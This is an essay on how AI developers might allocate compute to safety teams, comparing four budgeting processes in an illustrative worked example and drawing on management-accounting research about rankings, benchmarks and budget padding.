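*Budget ratcheting and performance* (2011) found that an internal benchmark made it possible to compare units in 23 U.S. Army hospitals, where a common claim was that their work was too unusual to compare. Teams elsewhere often raise the same objection. The paper also found that departments' performance got worse or better depending on the gap between their spending under a ratcheting budget and the benchmark. But hospitals have records from thousands of departments doing similar work, while an AI developer may have six safety teams that each do different work.

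A developer can sensibly compare teams on what a standard test costs, how long it takes or how far off their forecasts were. Comparing a theory group's discoveries with the number of flaws a testing team finds makes less sense. A team of three also has little reason to compete with a team of twelve on total results. Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez (2009), in *Relative Performance Compensation, Contests, and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that contests remove the effect of shocks that hit all participants but work less well when the participants differ in ability.

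The most serious drawback of comparing teams may be that they stop helping each other. Suppose leadership judges each of five teams against the average of the other four. If one team shares a tool that improves every other team's result by 4 points, the company gains 16 points of safety research, but the relative score of the team that shared the tool falls by 4.

Holzhacker and colleagues studied this problem at an industrial services company whose units share specialised staff and equipment. When setting targets, its managers gave peers' results less weight where cooperation was more important and more weight where those results filtered out noise better. Strategic Finance's *Peer Performance and Budgetary Targets*, a summary of the study, explains that cooperation was most useful when units were close together, offered similar services and were busy at different times. Similar services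 should also make units easier to compare, so the units best suited to comparison may be the ones that most need to cooperate. Safety teams that share a cluster, software and test models are in much the same position. The study shows how managers set targets but doesn't measure how much a different policy would have reduced cooperation.

Rankings can also affect how honestly teams ask for resources. *The effect of rankings on honesty in budget reporting* (Brown, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 180 undergraduates worked in pairs. One student in each pair knew what a project cost and requested a budget for it. That student kept any money the project didn't need, and the other student got what was left of the project's earnings. After each round, the experimenters ranked the students who requested budgets, in groups of six. The rankings didn't affect pay.

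| Basis of the ranking | Share of the available surplus that requesters kept |
|---|---|
| Their own earnings | 84% |
| Chance | 68% |
| Both their own and their partner's earnings | 56% |
| Their partner's earnings | 45% |

Ranking people on their own earnings made them pad more. Ranking them on their partner's earnings seemed to make them pad less, although the difference from the random ranking was only borderline significant. The effects lasted through all ten rounds. If a developer published a ranking of safety teams by how much compute they had won, the teams would probably pad their requests more. Ranking teams by how little they asked for could reduce padding, but would also reward teams that gave up on important experiments.

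Showing teams each other's full requests may not help either. Fisher and colleagues found that sharing budgets and results reduced padding in some conditions. But Paz, Reichert and Woods (2014), in *How does Peer Honesty Affect Focal Manager Honesty*, found that people became less honest when they saw all their peers' reports. They used their peers' padding to justify their own, even when they knew only some peers were padding. Padding that every team shares won't show up in a comparison, so leadership still needs outside reviews of costs.

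### Targets for inputs and targets for results

Input targets cover what a developer puts into safety work, such as compute, staff and days of testing. Result targets cover what the work achieves, such as the number of planted problems a detector finds. A developer needs both, because it can spend a lot on a method that doesn't work.

A relative input target can't show that spending is enough, because subtracting the peers' average removes shared mistakes along with shared shocks. Suppose five developers each need 100 units of safety research to make their next model acceptably safe, and each funds 40. Each developer matches the average of the other four, so the comparison shows no gap. It would also show no gap if they all funded 10 or 100, because the calculation doesn't include the amount they need.

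Targets that compare results between companies have the same limitation. If four companies' detectors each find 24 of 40 planted problems and a fifth company's finds 28, the fifth company has the best detector, but it still misses 12. A company deciding whether to release a model needs an absolute standard, such as finding at least 38 of the 40, and should set it before seeing the results. If the detector misses that standard, the company needs to delay the release or find another safeguard, even if it spends more on safety than any of its competitors.

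A comparison is still useful for judging the people who built the detector. If a new model made every team's detector worse and theirs declined the least, they probably did good work, and leadership shouldn't punish them for missing the standard. But leadership should be cautious about adding a public ranking. *Rankings, Performance, and Sabotage* (2018) found that ranking people increased both performance and sabotage. An absolute target appeared to reduce the sabotage, but people with an absolute target performed better without a ranking.

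## One budget year worked through under four processes

This example applies four budgeting processes to the same year at an invented developer, whose figures are all illustrative. The developer has 1,000 units of research compute in the first quarter, 1,400 in the second, 2,000 in the third and 2,800 in the fourth. That growth rate is close to the fourfold yearly rise in Anthropic's compute spending, which Gan treats as a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers.

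Its leadership could set the safety budget in four ways:

- a fixed amount of 80 units a quarter, set once a year
- a fixed share of 8% of research compute
- a shared pool, to which safety teams apply each quarter and from which leadership approves or refuses requests
- a ring-fenced 6%, which leadership can move only by a recorded decision, plus a 2% reserve that safety teams receive when an agreed trigger fires

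| Units of compute | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 7,200 |
| Fixed amount | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| Fixed share | 80 | 112 | 160 | 224 | 576 |
| Ring-fence | 60 | 84 | 120 | 168 | 432 |
| Reserve | 20 | 28 | 40 | 56 | 144 |
| Needed for planned safety work | 80 | 100 | 120 | 160 | 460 |

The fixed amount starts at 8% of research compute and falls to 5.7%, 4.0% and 2.9% over the next three quarters. If research compute had grown by only 10% a quarter, the share would have ended the year at 6%. A fixed amount is also safer when chips fail to arrive. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its filing that its main cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could put their own needs first. If that cut research compute to 700 units, the fixed share would provide 56 units, while the fixed amount would still provide 80.

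### The assumptions

A quarter of the planned safety work is standard tests, half is the main line of research and a quarter is a second line. The compute needed for the whole programme doubles over the year because the models get bigger. When the safety teams have too little compute, they use it for the tests first, then the main line, then the second line. They have enough staff throughout, and any compute beyond what the programme needs counts as wasted.

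Under the fixed amount and the fixed share, leadership approves a list of projects and takes until the end of the quarter to approve a replacement for one of them. Under the ring-fence, the head of safety can move compute between safety projects immediately. Other teams borrow the reserve while nobody needs it, and they owe it back, unit for unit, until the end of the year.

The shared pool takes more guesswork because the result depends on what leadership approves. This example assumes that teams ask for exactly what they need, and that leadership approves every test a release requires but only half the compute in each research request. Projects return any compute they no longer need to the pool.

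Nothing goes wrong in the first quarter. The fixed amount and the fixed share each cover all 80 units of planned work. The ring-fence covers 60, which leaves nothing for the second line of research, and the shared pool covers 50.

### Second quarter: a line of research fails

Halfway through the second quarter, an experiment shows that the main line of research can't work. The 25 units it has used by then were well spent, since they produced that answer. What happens to the other 25 depends on the budget process.

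With the fixed share, the team can't switch to a replacement before the quarter ends, so it wastes those 25 units and does 75 units of useful work out of a possible 100. It also has 12 units more than its programme needs. With the fixed amount, the team also wastes 25 units, but it was already 20 units short, so it does only 55.

Under the shared pool, the main line has received only 25 units. The unused half goes back to the pool, where capability teams can use it. Nothing is wasted, but the safety teams do only 50 units of work. Under the ring-fence, the head of safety moves the 25 units to the second line and to a replacement for the main one, and the teams put all 84 of their units to good use.

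### Third quarter: a new model needs more tests

In the third quarter, the developer's new model turns out to be far better at hacking than anyone expected. It needs 60 units of extra tests on top of the 30 units of standard tests, which brings the quarter's safety work to 180 units.

The fixed amount can't cover the tests even if all safety research stops, because they need 90 units and the team has 80. Leadership has to find more compute, delay the release or drop some tests. This example assumes that it drops some tests. The fixed share provides 160 units, enough for all the tests and for 70 of the 90 units of planned research.

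In the shared pool, leadership approves the extra tests because the danger is obvious, and funds half the research as usual, for a total of 135 units. With the ring-fence, the hacking score sets off a trigger, so the testers get the quarter's 40 reserve units and take back 20 of the 48 that other teams borrowed earlier in the year. This covers every test without taking anything from research. If the reserve had lapsed at the end of each quarter, the testers would have been 20 units short.

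### Fourth quarter: a launch needs chips

In the fourth quarter, leadership wants to move 30% of the safety teams' planned compute to a product launch. Under the fixed amount, this would free 24 units, less than 1% of the company's research compute, and leave the safety teams with 56 units for 160 units of work. Under the shared pool, the safety teams' compute would fall from 100 units to 70.

The fixed share falls from 224 units to 157, which still covers almost all the planned work. By then the company's compute has grown faster than what its safety programme needs, so leadership could fairly argue that the teams had more than they could use.

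A 30% cut to the ring-fence would leave 118 units. Under the company's rules, a cut that large needs the directors' approval. This example assumes they refuse, so the safety teams finish all their work with 8 units to spare. If the directors agreed, the teams would be 42 units short and worse off than with the fixed share, since no trigger has fired and they couldn't use the reserve.

### The year's totals

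The safety teams could have done 520 units of useful work over the year, including the extra tests.

| Process | Useful work funded | Refused or left undone | Wasted | Who had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 271 | 249 | 25 | Leadership, on the replacement project, the tests and the cut |
| Fixed share | 472 | 48 | 37 | Leadership, on the replacement project and the cut; safety teams, on which research to postpone |
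| Shared pool | 305 | 215 | 0 | Leadership, on every request |
| Ring-fence and reserve | 484 | 36 | 8 | Head of safety, on the failed project; directors, on the cut. The extra tests followed a rule agreed beforehand |

The shared pool has no waste, so a company that judged its process by how many chips sat idle would choose it, even though the pool leaves 215 units of useful work undone.

The ring-fence leads the fixed share by only 12 units, and that lead comes from letting the head of safety move compute at once, a rule any of these processes could adopt. With the same rule, the fixed share's total would rise from 472 to 497, more than the ring-fence achieves. The ring-fence and reserve also protect research when a model needs unexpected tests, and the whole budget when leadership wants chips for something else. They left 84 units of reserve with other teams, so the safety teams used 492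 units, compared with 509 under the fixed share.

Gan found that a developer loses little by committing to a constant share early, unless safety work also advances capability. This finding gives some support to the fixed share, but Gan's test compared constant shares only with each other, so it can't show whether a reserve would do better.

The totals depend on how quickly the cost of safety work rises.

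| Cost of the planned work over the year | Useful work available | Fixed amount | Fixed share | Shared pool | Ring-fence and reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 380 | 276 | 360 | 235 | 360 |
| Doubles | 520 | 271 | 472 | 305 | 484 |
| Grows as fast as research compute | 636 | 270 | 481 | 364 | 492 |

If costs stay flat, the fixed share and the ring-fence achieve the same amount, and both waste well over 100 units. In that case, a fixed amount with a reserve for extra tests would have achieved nearly as much with less. If costs grow as fast as compute, even 8% leaves about a quarter of the work undone.

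### What a different leadership would do with the pool

The assumption that leadership funds half of all research requests is arbitrary, so the table shows the useful work funded over the year at different funding rates, with costs doubling as before.

| Research requests approved | With the 30% cut | Without the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 234 | 255 |
| 50% | 305 | 335 |
| 75% | 376 | 415 |
| 100% | 447 | 495 |

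If leadership approved every request and made no fourth-quarter cut to the safety teams, the pool would fund more useful work than the ring-fence does. With the cut, the pool does better than the fixed amount as long as leadership approves more than 38% of research requests. According to reports, OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute, so the team's members would probably have estimated their approval rate at below 38%.

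Teams would also adapt. Once they noticed that leadership halves their research requests, they could ask for twice as much and get what they need. Until leadership noticed the padding, this slack would raise the total to 447 even with the cut.

OpenAI has described using a process much like the shared pool to allocate compute across all its research. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and Jakub Pachocki went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, ranked them and allocated compute to match. Chen said the hardest decisions were about the projects they couldn't support, and that staff were very creative in trying to make "backroom deals" for chips. Ranking projects this often can move compute quickly to a promising idea, but a safety project has to compete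 for compute again at each review, against projects whose benefits are often easier to show. The interview is a year old, and Chen didn't say how safety projects fared.

### Years in which the ring-fence does worse

In a year without surprises, the fixed share covers all 460 units of planned work. The ring-fence covers only 424, because the reserve goes to other teams all year while the second line of research waits for compute. All 36 missing units fall in the first half of the year, which makes the loss more serious if Gan is right that safety knowledge is worth most when a company gains it early.

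The fixed share wastes 116 units that year. A company that cared more about the waste than the delayed research might still prefer the ring-fence. It could also narrow the gap by releasing part of an untouched reserve to research in the last month of each quarter, if the teams had experiments ready.

A badly chosen trigger can do more damage. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss usually means a stronger model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't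 depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

Suppose the invented developer had tied its reserve to pretraining loss alone, and the new model had gained its hacking ability from reinforcement learning. The trigger would not have fired, and the testers would have had to take 60 units from research. The year's total would have dropped from 484 to 424, well below the 472 under the fixed share. A trigger based on a general capability score, like the one ptd proposes, could fail similarly if a model improved greatly at hacking but very little at anything else.

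A trigger can also fire too easily. If false alarms release the reserve in the first two quarters and the testers have no use for it, the company wastes 48 units. It then has only 40 units left for the real emergency in the third quarter, and the year's total is 464.

But the safety teams might prefer the false alarms. If the rules let them use released compute for research, they could fill the gaps in the first half of the year and finish with 500 units of useful work. A team that is short of compute therefore has a reason to argue for loose triggers, and leadership has a reason to argue for strict ones, so it makes sense for an independent director to approve the wording.

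### Signs an outsider could look for

If a developer regularly reported the share of research compute it devoted to safety, an outsider could often tell from that figure alone which process it used. These are the shares a developer would have reported under each process in the year with three surprises.

| Process | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 8.0% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
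| Fixed share | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Shared pool | 5.0% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Ring-fence and reserve | 6.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

If safety's share of the budget shrinks steadily while the company grows, that suggests a fixed amount, whatever percentage the company announced at the start. A share that fluctuates and drops before launches suggests a pool. A working ring-fence keeps the share at or above a minimum during a launch, and a working reserve raises it soon after a known incident.

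One figure isn't enough to tell the four processes apart. Anthropic's estimate of 6% for a week in July would fit a ring-fence, a fixed amount whose share is falling, or a pool in an average week. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their compute allocation as often as every two weeks. Reports that frequent would show what happened just before and after each launch, which a yearly average would hide.

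They would also have each report describe about 30 projects not labelled as capability research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capability research, the 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), though readers would still have to recognise it from the description. If only a fiftieth of the compute were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45% for one report but grow over several.

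Companies' own descriptions of their planning offer weaker evidence. Anthropic's filing describes a shared pool, but that doesn't rule out guaranteed hours for its safety teams. Gan notes that Anthropic also says in the filing that it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. An outsider could tell whether a trigger or a leadership decision caused such a delay only if the company had published a threshold beforehand.

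The same check applies to incidents. Last summer, OpenAI paused some of its training and added monitoring, which showed that its leadership was willing to act. But if no published rule required either step, the same leaders could have decided differently.

Outside testers can reveal that a developer left too little time for testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around all the model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. One such case may have an innocent explanation, but if this happens at every launch, the company is probably setting the launch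 date first and giving testers whatever time is left.

The best evidence is in the company's own records, which embedded evaluators could examine. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have, which should be enough to see who moved compute and when. If a company redacts the figures, evaluators may at least be able to tell the public that something important is missing. For example, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted its report and whether its findings depended on the missing parts.
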